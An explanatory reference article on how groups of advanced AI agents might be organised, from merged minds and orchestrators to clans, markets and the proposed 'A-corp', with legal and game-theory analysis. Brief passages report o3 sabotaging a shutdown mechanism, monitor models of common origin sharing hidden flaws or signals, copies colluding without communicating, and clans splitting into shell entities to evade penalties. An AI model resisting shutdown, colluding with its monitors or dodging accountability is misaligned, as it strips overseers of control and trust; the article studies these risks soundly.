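# How advanced AI agents might be organised, from one unified agent to many independent ones

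## One agent, many agents and the range between them

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over many steps and chooses its own actions along the way. Developers already run agents in groups, and groups of more advanced agents could be organised in very different ways. At one extreme, all the running programs would act as a single agent with one set of goals and one plan. At the other, each program would be a separate individual with its own goals and possessions, and would deal with the others much as strangers do in a market. Most proposed designs fall between these extremes. How the agents are organised affects whether shutting down one program stops anything and whom a court should hold responsible when a group of them does harm.

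### What copies share

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and a network's response to an input depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, describes how such networks are usually developed. Developers train a large network to predict human-made data, fine-tune it in rounds (further training on narrower material, or with rewards for success at set tasks), and then freeze the weights. An instance is one running copy of the resulting model. Its context is the text and data it is currently processing, and other instances have no access to it unless a person or program passes it on.

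A company might be staffed entirely by 1,000 instances of one model. One instance negotiates with a steel supplier, another answers complaints, and another keeps the accounts. They have the same weights, and so the same skills and broadly the same dispositions. But they have different information. The negotiator, for example, knows the supplier's last offer, and the accountant does not. Because the weights are frozen, whatever the negotiator learns in its work stays in its context or in the files it writes. If the company later fine-tunes the negotiator on past deals, its weights will also differ from those of the other instances.

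A copy can also keep the original's experience. Genewein and colleagues point out that a digital system's memory can be duplicated as exactly as its code. The company could therefore pause the negotiator on Friday and start forty copies on Monday, each with a record of the same talks. Instances of one model can also pool what they learn by averaging the changes that training would make to each one's weights.

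### Why counting is hard

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a phone user in 2030 who accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself. They consult another developer's model, send small open-source agents to probe nearby routers, and coordinate with the household's voice assistant. Three months later the FBI arrives, because something in this group of systems routed the connection through a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and none of the surviving systems admits to making the decision. The original assistant and its copies might be one agent, since they began identical, or eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. The other developer's model might be counted with them or separately.

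Much of the difficulty in deciding what counts as one agent comes from things that AI agents can do and people cannot. An instance may exist for only a few minutes. A long-lived agent may have its weights, instructions and context replaced until nothing of the original remains, and when an agent is copied, either of the resulting two could be considered the original. Nobody can yet read an agent's goals from its weights, so observers have to infer them from behaviour, and two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

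It is hard to match a participant in a conversation to a physical or computational unit. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews the candidates that the philosopher David Chalmers discussed in 2025. The model is an abstract function and does not change during a conversation, whereas a participant would. The hardware is also a poor match, since one conversation can move between machines and one chip can serve many conversations at once. A virtual instance is one model's run through a conversation, wherever the computing happens, so it does not last the whole conversation if the service switches models halfway. The remaining candidate is the thread, which follows the conversation across such switches.

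Arbel and colleagues count agents by their goals rather than by these units. They define an agent as any entity or collection of entities that acts to bring about a reasonably coherent set of goals. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna takes the blame for whatever Betty does. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna does not deter Betty, and the law needs to treat them as two agents. If instead each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's offences and sign her property over to Betty. Only a penalty that falls on both will then deter either, so for the purpose of deterrence they are one agent.

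The company's staff could fall under either case even with identical weights, because a goal can refer to its holder. Training a model to be helpful might make it want the customer to get help, or want to be the one who helps. A thousand copies that want the customer to get help share a goal, but if each wants to be the one who helps, they have a thousand different goals with the same wording and may compete for customers.

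There is a little evidence on how current models treat their copies. Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the same prompt included a warning that the model would never run again, and a model could react to that warning without treating its copies as itself.

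Rules can also determine how many agents there are. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) simulates three sets of market rules for the same copied skill. In the first market, the copy is a new supplier that owns the skill and collects the payment. In the second, it is a temporary worker without an account, which performs a task under licence from the original's owner and then disappears. In the third, it is a successor that inherits the original's commitments but not its balance. The technical record of the finished task is the same in all three. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) treats identity over time similarly. Two copies may hold the same memories, but only the one with authority to resume counts as the continuation. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) says that whether two tightly coupled parts are one agent or two depends on the designer's purposes,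 and notes that some systems merge small agents under heavy load and split them again afterwards.

Decrees of this kind determine who owes what and who gets paid, but not how the copies will behave. Two instances registered as rival suppliers may still fix prices, for example. Predicting their behaviour requires knowing about goals, information and control, so the two ends of the range are best defined in those terms.

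A **unified agent** is a system whose parts share goals and information and act on one plan. **Independent agents** have their own goals, information and resources, and none of them can rewrite or direct another. The company would be a unified agent if every instance read and wrote one shared memory, pursued only the company's goals and carried out its part of a common plan. That plan might come from an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. The same 1,000 instances would be independent agents if each had its own budget, private files and goals, and worked for the others only under contract. Each definition has several conditions, and a group of agents can meet some but not others, as when a company's instances share weights and an employer but have separate contexts.

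### One agent and one ruler

The number of agents in a world is separate from the number of powers that rule it, though writers on advanced AI often confuse the two. They are especially easy to confuse when discussing a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton if nothing else could thwart its plans. So could a democratic world republic, which might contain "an enormous variety of independent agents", each pursuing its own ends. In a multipolar world, several powers persist and none can overrule the rest. Those powers might be states with millions of citizens, or a handful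 of AI systems that are each tightly unified.

| | One power at the top | Several powers, none able to overrule the rest |
|---|---|---|
| **Each power is a unified agent** | One machine that nothing else can threaten | A few rival AI systems, each acting on one plan |
| **Each power contains many agents** | A democratic world republic | States, or companies of independent AI agents |

The company could fit in either row without being a singleton. Even if it were perfectly unified internally, competitors and courts could still stop it.

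Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. That history shows authority moving to larger units, and if the trend continues there will be fewer rulers. But a nation state contains far more separate decision-makers than a band of hunter-gatherers did, so the trend gives no reason to expect fewer agents. Bostrom also allowed that a machine singleton might deliberately increase its internal diversity where that served its goals.

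In one borderline case he describes, all sufficiently advanced individuals come to hold fundamentally the same values. He would count them, together with those values, as an "agency" and hence a singleton. They would share goals but might still lack shared information and a common plan, and so fall short of being a unified agent.

### How the framing developed

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes groups among the possible forms of superintelligence. It defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system (as worded in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*). According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, such a system does best at work that can be divided into parts for its members to do in parallel. The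 definition sets a standard for performance but doesn't specify how unified the system must be. Bostrom does contrast a loosely integrated collective with an emerging "unified super-intellect" in a passage on whether the internet might "wake up", which organism.earth reproduces.

Many people in AI safety assumed that a system of rational agents would behave as one agent. They drew on a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility, where utility is a numerical score for each outcome. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) called the case for this assumption extraordinarily weak. He answered that the conditions are easy to meet, since even an agent that does nothing, or acts only once, meets them. The theorem also doesn't carry over from individual agents to groups.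 There is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents, and rational agents who interact can end up with one outcome when all of them would prefer another. Drexler's alternative was comprehensive AI services, a world in which many systems perform bounded tasks, including developing new services, and agents are one kind of product among others.

Drexler thought it more fundamental that someone dealing with several agents can choose to consult one or its competitor, a choice that is lost when the agents are modelled as a single entity. The strength of this argument depends on how the agents are linked. If two of the company's instances consult the same memory and follow the same plan, a customer gains nothing by choosing between them. Drexler accepted that services could be combined into a unitary agent, and that evolutionary pressure might produce one unintentionally. His argument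 refutes the claim that unity follows automatically from rationality, but it doesn't establish how often unity would arise in other ways.

Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, considered groups of artificial general intelligences (AGIs), a case that Drexler's services do not cover. An AGI is a system with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks. Ngo expected developers either to train AGIs in groups or to train one and copy it many times to get more work done, which is how the 1,000-instance company would arise. He distinguished the resulting "collective AGI" from a single AGI made of modules and from a network of services. Its members are fairly alike and may start out identical, but each is generally intelligent, can fill many roles, and might have large-scale goals of its own. They cooperate because it suits their individual incentives, whereas the modules of a single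 AGI work together because one training process shaped them for one objective. Ngo thought a collective would probably be less goal-directed than a single AGI of equal intelligence, since its members could work towards different goals. He also thought competition among members might push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour, and he did not say which form was safer overall.

In a comment under the post, Donald Hobson doubted that the line between one AI and several "carves reality at the joints". He thought that some cases are clearly one or clearly many, but that many in between are ambiguous, as some are between a planet and a lump of ice. His example was iterated distillation and amplification, a proposed training method in which a model repeatedly learns to imitate a person assisted by copies of the model. The result is a single imitator, perhaps a single network, but if the imitation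 is perfect, it is also equivalent to an exponentially large number of people consulting one another.

Hobson suggested ways to sharpen the concept. Under one test, there are several AIs if their final goals differ enough for game theory to describe their dealings, for example when one program randomises its actions so that another can't predict them. Under another, there are several if two sets of computers would both keep pursuing goals after every cable between them was cut. He also listed nine degrees of relatedness between AI systems, from bit-for-bit identity, through a common ancestor in memory and a common network without common memory, to entirely different architectures.

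Hobson's tests can give conflicting results for the 1,000-instance company, even if all its instances want the same thing. If the cables between two halves of the company were cut, both halves would carry on working, so by that test it is at least two agents. It also counts as one agent, because no instance has a reason to hide its next move from another. Hobson's comment drew no direct reply, and Ngo's long exchange with another commenter, Wei Dai, began with what Ngo meant by "safer". The objection counts against classifying every system as either one agent or many. It is much weaker against a range with two defined ends, because Hobson accepted that clear cases exist at both.

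Genewein and colleagues write that a single artificial superintelligence may consist of millions of instances. To avoid having to separate individuals from collectives, they set the threshold above both, requiring a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. This is a workable measure of capability, but it does not help decide whom to hold responsible or what a shutdown would end. Their report lists the formation of group agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger scale, new kinds of algorithm and AI-driven improvement of AI. A group agent is a group that can hold aims and make decisions distinct from those of its members, and their example is a fully automated corporation. They expect such groups could form under central direction or through markets, and they leave open whether a collective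 of near-identical models would gain the benefits that human groups draw from diversity.

### What can count as evidence

The populations of advanced AI agents in question do not exist yet, so the available evidence is indirect. Conceptual analysis, such as the twins example, can establish what would make a thousand instances one agent, but not how often that would happen. Mathematical results hold wherever their conditions are met, so their value depends on whether real systems meet those conditions. Arguments from cost, competition and security give reasons to expect movement towards one unified agent or towards many independent ones, but the reasons conflict and seldom show how large the effects would be.

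Biology and human organisations provide long records of parts that merged and parts that stayed separate. AI agents differ most in being able to copy their memories, which neither cells nor employees can do, so the comparison is weakest there. Experiments on present models can vary one condition at a time, such as whether instances share a memory, but the tasks are artificial and later models may behave differently. Deployed groups of agents face real tasks with real stakes, but investigators have to work from whatever logs survive and can rarely rerun events with one thing changed.

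## The intermediate forms and what sets them apart

Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah, has about 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from one root system. Each trunk is in one sense an individual tree, since someone can cut it down and leave the others standing, but by some estimates the whole grove is the largest single organism on Earth. *The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) considers a gardener who plants a cutting of Pando somewhere else, or grafts a branch from a different aspen onto one of its trunks. The cutting would have Pando's genes but not its roots, and the branch would have only the roots. Whether either counts as part of Pando depends on why someone is asking.

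People seldom face this question about each other, because a person's body, mind and ambition go together. The equivalent parts of an AI system need not, and a user who talks about "the AI" could mean one conversation, the model behind it, or a family of models that keeps its name and character through many updates. One set of weights can also produce several characters, such as a polite assistant and a sneaky one. Kulveit thinks developers could probably also recreate a character on different weights by fine-tuning another model on enough data.

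This matters for safety plans that set AI systems against each other, for example by rewarding one for finding faults in another's work. Game theory can predict how such a contest will go only once someone has decided who the players are. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence, with a point for every hit. It is easy to stage a fight this way but hard to have a real one, because the same mind plans both the thrust and the parry. Two instances of a model might likewise only appear to compete. The comparison is closest when they share a memory. Instances with separate contexts are less like a pair of hands, because each has to guess what the other will do from their similarity.

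### What can vary separately

AI agents can be alike or different in at least six ways: their weights, their memory, their goals, who controls them, who holds their resources, and what they take themselves to be. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”*, a blog post about AI safety, discusses the first three in detail.

Strictly, two models share weights only if every number matches. In a looser sense, they share weights if developers fine-tuned both from the same original. The looser sense matters when developers use one model to monitor another, because models with a common origin are more likely to share a hidden flaw and may more easily pass each other signals that people miss.

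Agents can also share memory to different degrees. Suppose a model writes some code, and a developer then adds an instruction to check that code for security flaws. The writer and the checker have the same context up to that point. They also share activations, the intermediate numbers the network computed as it processed the original request. If those activations encoded a decision to hide a flaw, the checker could use them too. The developer can prevent this by putting the new instruction at the beginning, which forces the network to recompute the activations for everything after it. The checker then has the writer's text but not its activations, although it may still reach the same decision because it has the same weights. Longer-lasting memory, such as a shared set of notes, matters most when the weights are frozen, because a plan then has few other ways to develop between sessions.

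Shared weights and shared memory do not guarantee shared goals. In one example from the post, a single model plays red, blue and green in a game, and developers train each colour's moves on that colour's score. All three players have the same weights and see the same text, but red gains nothing by helping green. The separation is incomplete, because all three scores also shape the earlier stages of computation that the players share. Developers could also do the reverse and reward models from two companies as a single player while they take turns in a conversation. But shared reward is only a clue to shared goals, because a trained system can pursue something other than what it was rewarded for.

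Control and resources matter more once agents work in the world. An agent that directs another gives it instructions, which the other might refuse. An agent that can rewrite another can edit its memory or weights so that it no longer refuses. A developer can both direct and rewrite a model, whereas an employer can only direct a human employee. Resources include money, computing power and legal permissions such as licences. An agent with its own goals and nobody directing it is still dependent if another agent pays for the computers it runs on.

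How a system defines itself might affect how it treats the others. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes research that distinguished six ways of drawing the boundary of an AI self: the weights, the instance, the collective, the lineage, the character, and the model together with the software around it. A commenter on *Different senses* proposed judging where the boundary lies by "revealed identity", meaning whether an AI thinks of another as itself, if it thinks about such things at all, and whether the two cooperate roughly as one would with oneself. Looking inside the network may not settle the question. *This Is So Claude!* points out that finding a way to control a trait such as sycophancy does not reveal the boundaries of a single mind.

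In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly to reduce the risk that they would resist being shut down. Arbel and colleagues argue that this will not have the desired effect if the agent that resists is something other than the weights, such as one conversation or a group of instances.

Philosophers distinguish between a type, which is a kind of thing, and a token, which is one example of it. The word "level", for instance, contains two tokens of the letter type "e". The thousand instances that staff the company in the earlier example are tokens of one type, despite their different histories. Fine-tuning the negotiator would begin to turn it into a new type. If a system's weights changed continually as it worked, each copy would start becoming a new type as soon as it was made. Shutting down one token destroys whatever only that token knew, but leaves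 the type and its dispositions unchanged.

### One mind with many parts

The most unified arrangement is a merged mind, in which separate minds become one. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, imagined this for people. Artificial connections between two brains might at first only improve communication. Enough of them would do the reverse of a split-brain operation, in which surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of a brain. AI systems might merge by pooling their memories and combining their weights. After a full merger, there would be no separate agents to overrule each other, and any remaining disagreement would be indecision within one mind.

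A merged mind breaks down if its parts lose contact for long enough to form separate memories and plans. This could take a while. A commenter on Kulveit's post noted that the two halves of a split-brain patient still largely cooperate, perhaps because they spent a lifetime learning to predict each other. The commenter suggested that AI systems trained together might do the same, but was unsure how far the analogy went. It seems weakest for systems that merged only recently, which would have had little time to learn to predict each other.

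A supermind is a mind that contains and controls many subordinate minds. Unlike the parts of a merged mind, these can be separate for a while. If the company were a supermind, its central system might copy itself, train the copy on steel contracts and send it out to negotiate for six months. The specialist would have its own memory and slightly different weights, and might know far more about steel than the centre. At the end, the centre would absorb whatever was useful and close the specialist down. A specialist owns nothing, cannot choose its own objectives and cannot refuse an update, so the centre settles any disagreement by overruling or rewriting the specialist. The centre loses this control if a specialist's goals change and it hides this, or if it is too far away for the centre to correct it in time.

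Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) describe a similar cycle in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. An agent with a hard problem starts copies of itself, gives each a subtask and later recombines the results. A copy that gets stuck can start its own group, which dissolves when the problem is solved. They expect advanced AI to grow as a city does and think the picture of a single titanic mind is "almost certainly wrong". But a supermind would split and recombine in the same way. If the first agent can rewrite and dissolve its copies whenever it likes, they belong to one mind, however much they argue. The copies form a society only if some of them can keep their goals and resources against the first agent's wishes.

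An orchestrator usually has less control over its temporary sub-agents than a supermind has over its parts, though the two can look alike from outside. The orchestrator directs its sub-agents without changing their weights, and they may come from several developers. Each sub-agent has little information beyond its assignment and returns a finished result, and most of what it learned while working is lost when it shuts down.

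Arbel and colleagues show how permissions could work in such a group, using their example of the home-internet assistant. The assistant acts as orchestrator and holds a master key, a secret code that proves its authority. It issues each sub-agent a token, a digital pass that allows only certain actions. One copy of the assistant can inspect the network's settings but not change them, another can spend up to $100, and the small open-source agents can look at nearby routers and take notes. If a sub-agent objects to its task, the orchestrator can ignore the objection, revoke the token and start a replacement. The arrangement is vulnerable because one bad plan from the orchestrator misdirects every sub-agent. Failures can also be hard to investigate, since nobody can question a sub-agent that no longer exists.

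### Many copies of one mind

Chatbot services run many instances of one model, often with no shared memory. Each instance acts on its own context, and none decides for the rest. Two instances can give contradictory advice without either having a record of the other's answer. The group therefore has no way to settle disagreements, though the developer can change every instance at once by changing the weights.

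The instances might still coordinate without exchanging messages. Kulveit's explanation uses evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what choosing it would indicate about the rest of the world. If a system expects another with similar training to act in a certain way, it can treat this as evidence that it will do the same, and so as a reason to do it. However, each must believe that the other reasons as it does and faces a similar situation. Suppose one instance buys steel for the company and another of the same model sells it. Each can predict how the other will bargain, but the buyer cannot see the lowest price the seller may accept, because it is in the seller's context. Their predictions will also get worse as their contexts diverge or as developers fine-tune one of them.

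A clan is a group of copies that descend from one original and act for shared aims. The idea comes from writing about whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technology that would imitate a particular human brain in software closely enough to do that person's work. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers groups of emulations whose members would each accept deletion for the sake of the group. Shulman made a similar argument about intelligent software in general in a seminar that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

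Shulman's clan would save a copy of a worker at a moment of peak productivity. For each short job, it would start a new copy from that saved state and delete it when the job was done. For longer work, a copy would first study the material, and the clan would then save a new state from which to do the rest. Deleting copies before they have run for long would also protect the clan's values, because a long-running copy may come to want different things as a result of what it experiences.

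The clan thus prevents most disagreements, so it has little need to settle them. Its most important decision is which saved state to copy, because that fixes the skills and loyalties of every later copy. Because the clan deletes copies frequently, it also loses whatever they learned, unless it saves a new state and accepts some risk that the values have shifted.

Shulman suggested that members might agree to this because of their view of personal identity. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, and someone who agrees might regard being replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies.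 Shulman acknowledged that the survey asked about a person's successors, whereas members of a clan are more like siblings. But an original that cares equally about two future copies would prefer them to care equally about each other, so it has reason to instil that concern. Members might also accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death for their country.

A clan fails if a copy values its own existence enough to escape, or if members run for long enough to diverge. Shulman also argued that competition would favour clans over emulations that put themselves first. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, took this as another argument for the view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. A clan is less unified than a single mind, since copies working at the same time do not know what the others have learned. Chatbot services resemble a clan in that they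 start every conversation from the same weights, but a clan also requires aims that its members put before their own survival.

### Groups held together by rules

A group agent can have members who are not alike. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reviews the philosophical debate about whether companies are agents. Peter French argued that a company's organisational chart and rules form an internal decision structure, which turns the acts of individuals into a corporate decision. Christian List defines an agent more broadly, as anything with internal states that represent how things are, others that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. Suitably organised firms, courts and states all meet his definition.

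Manuel Velasquez objected that a company's actions always originate in its members. On his view, only individuals literally have intentions, because only they have conscious minds, and people merely speak as if the company had intentions too. This objection is serious where the members are human, but it is harder to apply to a fully automated firm. If the firm's AI members are not conscious, they have no better claim to literal intentions than the firm does. Velasquez could reply that nobody in such a firm intends anything. That might be right, but anyone predicting what the firm would do next would still need to know its aims and rules.

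In an automated firm, the agents that fill the relevant roles make the decisions. Evans and colleagues compare this to a courtroom, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined positions regardless of who occupies them. A firm could replace every model it uses and still pursue the same aims. Its members may not understand those aims. Evans and colleagues give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy. When members disagree, the firm follows its procedures, such as a vote or an appeal to a manager.

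The procedures fail if control passes to agents with conflicting goals. Arbel and colleagues describe an AI manager that gives a rival full authority over the firm's assets. Each manager knows that the other will spend the assets on its own projects, so each hurries to spend them first. The firm soon cannot pay for the computing power its managers run on.

The members of a coalition keep their own goals and resources and are bound only by what they have agreed. The philosopher Michael Bratman, whom Fourie also discusses, argued that people can act together through plans that fit with one another, without forming a group mind. The hard part is getting members to keep their promises. Shulman described how two states that distrust each other, each staffed by a different clan, might enforce a treaty against dangerous technology. They would form inspection teams with copies from both sides and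 run them inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. Any inspector could raise the alarm independently. Messages would be public, and short to prevent hidden codes. The states would regularly reset the teams to an earlier saved version, so that neither side would have to worry about the other using what its inspectors had seen.

Members of a coalition settle disputes according to the agreement, and anyone who breaks it is punished. The coalition breaks down when a member can cheat without being caught or becomes strong enough to ignore the punishment. Shulman's scheme also depends on each side knowing what its own inspectors want. He assumed that exhaustive psychological tests and direct observation of the software could establish this. Observers could not be as sure about present AI systems, because they still have to infer the systems' goals from behaviour.

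In a market, agents need to agree only on the terms of each exchange. Each agent controls its own property and can go elsewhere if it dislikes an offer. Courts or the market's operator deal with broken contracts. Markets break down when contracts become unenforceable, when one seller absorbs the others, or when supposed competitors collude. If Kulveit is right about similar systems, agents based on the same model may collude without communicating, so a regulator who counted the companies in such a market could badly overestimate how much they compete.

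An ecosystem of rival groups is looser still, because its members may not accept a common set of rules. It might contain clans, automated firms and states, each with its own internal arrangements. Conflicts between these groups end in bargaining, competition or force. Evans and colleagues favour using such rivalry deliberately. They suggest that a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm, and that the courts' AI could review the executive branch's risk assessments.

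*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) gives another reason to keep groups partly separate. For decades most researchers thought that excess acid caused peptic ulcers, and a single influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept working on the bacterial explanation and turned out to be right. If everyone had used the same methods and reacted to the same early results, the idea might have died out. On this view, the whole population can benefit when groups don't share all their information, even though each group would like to know more.

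An ecosystem ends when one group conquers or absorbs the rest. Its diversity can also disappear without any visible change if all the groups come to rely on the same model. The state's auditor and the company's hiring system might then share blind spots even though they have separate owners.

### Why one line cannot rank every form

The table gives the typical case for each form. Real systems will often combine features from several rows.

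| Form | Weights | Memory | Goals | Who can direct or rewrite members | Who holds resources | What members probably take themselves to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Merged mind** | Combined | Shared | Shared | No separate members remain | The whole | One self |
| **Supermind** | Shared at first; specialists may differ | Separate during a task, then absorbed | Set by the centre | The centre can do both | The centre | Parts of a larger mind |
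| **Orchestrator and sub-agents** | Same or different | Passed on as needed | Assigned for each task | The orchestrator directs | The orchestrator or its owner | Workers on one task |
| **Instances without shared memory** | Same | Separate | Alike, but may refer to each instance | The developer can do both; users direct | Developer and users | Unsettled |
| **Clan of copies** | Same original | Shared up to the moment of copying | Shared | Whoever chooses the saved state | The clan | The clan, or servants of its cause |
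| **Group agent** | Same or different | Shared according to role | The group's, with members' own beneath | Managers, within the rules | The group | Holders of a role |
| **Coalition** | Usually different | Shared where agreed | Separate, with some common aims | Nobody, beyond the agreement | Each member | Separate parties |
| **Market** | Same or different | Mostly private | Separate | Nobody | Each trader | Separate traders |
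| **Ecosystem of rival groups** | Same or different | Shared within groups | Conflicting between groups | Leaders, within each group | Each group | Members of one group |

These forms do not all fit in a single order from the merged mind to rival groups, because a form can be unified in one respect and divided in another. Instances without shared memory, for example, have identical weights but separate memories. An orchestrator's five sub-agents might come from five developers but read and write the same notes. The instances are more unified than the sub-agents in weights but less unified in memory, so neither arrangement is more unified overall.

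A total score across the dimensions would depend on how much weight each one received, and the right weights depend on the question. If a fault in training makes a model misread safety certificates, the thousand instances are all likely to make the same mistake, whereas the five sub-agents may disagree and discover the error. If someone plants a false statement in the shared notes, all five sub-agents may act on it, while a false statement in one instance's context affects only that instance.

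A single line is still useful for some comparisons. One arrangement is clearly more unified than another if it is at least as unified in every respect and more so in at least one. By this test, a supermind is more unified than a market of unrelated traders. The line can also show change over time. If the company gives its thousand instances a shared memory and changes nothing else, it moves towards the unified end. It can therefore make sense to debate whether AI systems will become more or less unified, even though some pairs of systems cannot be ranked. Mathematical criteria can make parts of the comparison more exact, but they also require a definition of what counts as a member and what counts as a goal.

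### How the law might count AI agents

Courts have to answer this question because someone has to pay when an AI agent does harm. Arbel and colleagues think the law needs two kinds of identity. Thin identity links each AI action to a human who can be held responsible for it, much as banks have to know whose money they are moving. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that penalties can influence the unit that caused the harm.

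They argue that thin identity is not enough because owners cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be absurd for the law to be able to punish only Wal-Mart. The company might have had no way of knowing, while the employee could have prevented the crime by not committing it. In the same way, they argue, penalties should fall on the AI agent where the human owner took reasonable care. This requires only that the agent has goals and changes its behaviour when an action would make them harder to achieve, not that it is conscious.

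To provide both kinds of identity, they propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name, and its owners would have to be publicly known. By default the owners could lose only what they had invested, but courts could hold them personally liable for fraud or for instructing the A-corp to do wrong. An A-corp would act through the same keys and passes that the home-internet assistant used. Whatever an AI did with a valid pass would count as the A-corp's act, and the A-corp could not escape liability by claiming that a sub-agent had exceeded its instructions.

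This deals with thin identity directly, because every valid pass can be traced to a registered owner. A court would not need to know how many instances were involved, which models they ran on, or whether the same agent acted on Monday and on Friday.

Thick identity is supposed to emerge from the agents' own interests. AI agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, and they would hold these through A-corps. The holder of the master key therefore has good reason to share full control only with systems that have the same goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine two instances of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. If the first holds the key, it might let the second research taxis to the airport and give it more permissions as trust grows. It might even employ a system with quite different goals and pay it a small share of the A-corp's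 resources to use as it likes. Key-holders will sometimes trust the wrong system, but an A-corp whose managers work against each other will tend to run out of money, so those that survive should be the ones that act on coherent goals.

Under the proposal, the most important dimensions would be who controls the keys and who holds the resources, which the law would treat as visible signs of shared goals that can't be observed directly. Weights and memory would matter only through their effect on whom the key-holder trusts. This makes it easy to count the agents in most of the forms. An orchestrator and its sub-agents under one key are one legal agent, and so is an automated firm. A market has as many legal agents as its traders have A-corps. The instances of a model could be one agent or a thousand, depending on whether they act under the same key.

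Clans are harder to govern through A-corps. If copies care only that their shared goal is achieved, each is willing to share full control with the others, so the whole clan can belong to one A-corp. The law then treats the clan as one agent, and a fine reduces what every member can do. But the clan could also divide itself among twenty A-corps. One of them might pass its assets to the others, then take illegal risks for their benefit. The same problem arises with the twins who care only that one of them succeeds. Arbel and colleagues say that their scheme can govern copies who care about one another "as long as those copies are contained within the same A-corp".

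Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage this kind of splitting, and they point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. That cost makes a separate company for every instance unlikely, but it is less of a deterrent to a clan that needs only twenty, and they note that people already use layers of subsidiaries to hide who is responsible. Courts can also reverse transfers meant to cheat creditors, which would help where the transfers can be traced. However, to treat the twenty A-corps as a single agent, a court would have to establish that the systems running them shared a goal, and the A-corp was designed so that courts would not have to do this.

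## Formal tests of whether a group acts as one agent

### Two factories and one number

Two agents can act as one to a greater or lesser degree. In an example made up for this reference, two AI agents each run a factory beside the same lake. Each chooses an output, q₁ or q₂. A factory earns 4q − q² from its own output q, and pollution costs each factory half the square of their combined output. Each one's utility is therefore

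4q − q² − 0.5(q₁ + q₂)²

Suppose each agent maximises its own utility plus w times the other's. At w = 0 it cares only about its own factory, and at w = 1 it cares about both equally.

Each agent raises its factory's output, q, until the extra income no longer exceeds the extra harm it counts. A small increase in output brings in 4 − 2q per unit and harms each factory by q₁ + q₂ per unit. The agent counts the harm to its own factory in full and the harm to the other at weight w, so it stops where 4 − 2q = (1 + w)(q₁ + q₂). Because the factories are alike, both agents choose q = 4/(4 + 2w).

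| w | Output of each | Total output | Utility of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

At w = 1, the agents choose what a single owner of both factories would choose. But they already get 84% of the possible gain at w = 0.5, when each still gives its own interests more weight than the other's.

The number w measures only how far the agents share goals, not whether they share information or control. Suppose both agents have w = 1, but each wrongly expects the other to produce 1. Each then cuts its own output to 0.5 and gets a utility of 1.25, less than it would get at w = 0.5 with correct expectations. Control can also replace shared goals. A regulator able to fix both outputs at 0.67 would achieve the same result as a single owner, even if neither agent cared about the other.

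### Predicting a group as if it were one agent

Observers have to infer a group's goals from its behaviour, so they need a test that doesn't require knowing w. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes that a group is a collective agent when a model that treats it as one rational agent correctly predicts its behaviour, including after someone intervenes to change its circumstances. Unlike many philosophers' accounts of collective agency, this test doesn't require the members to intend to act together.

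An investigator starts with a detailed causal model of what each member can choose and which variables affect which others. Every variable has a mechanism, the rule that produces its value. The mechanism behind a choice is the member's policy, and the mechanism behind the lake's pollution is the chemistry that turns output into harm.

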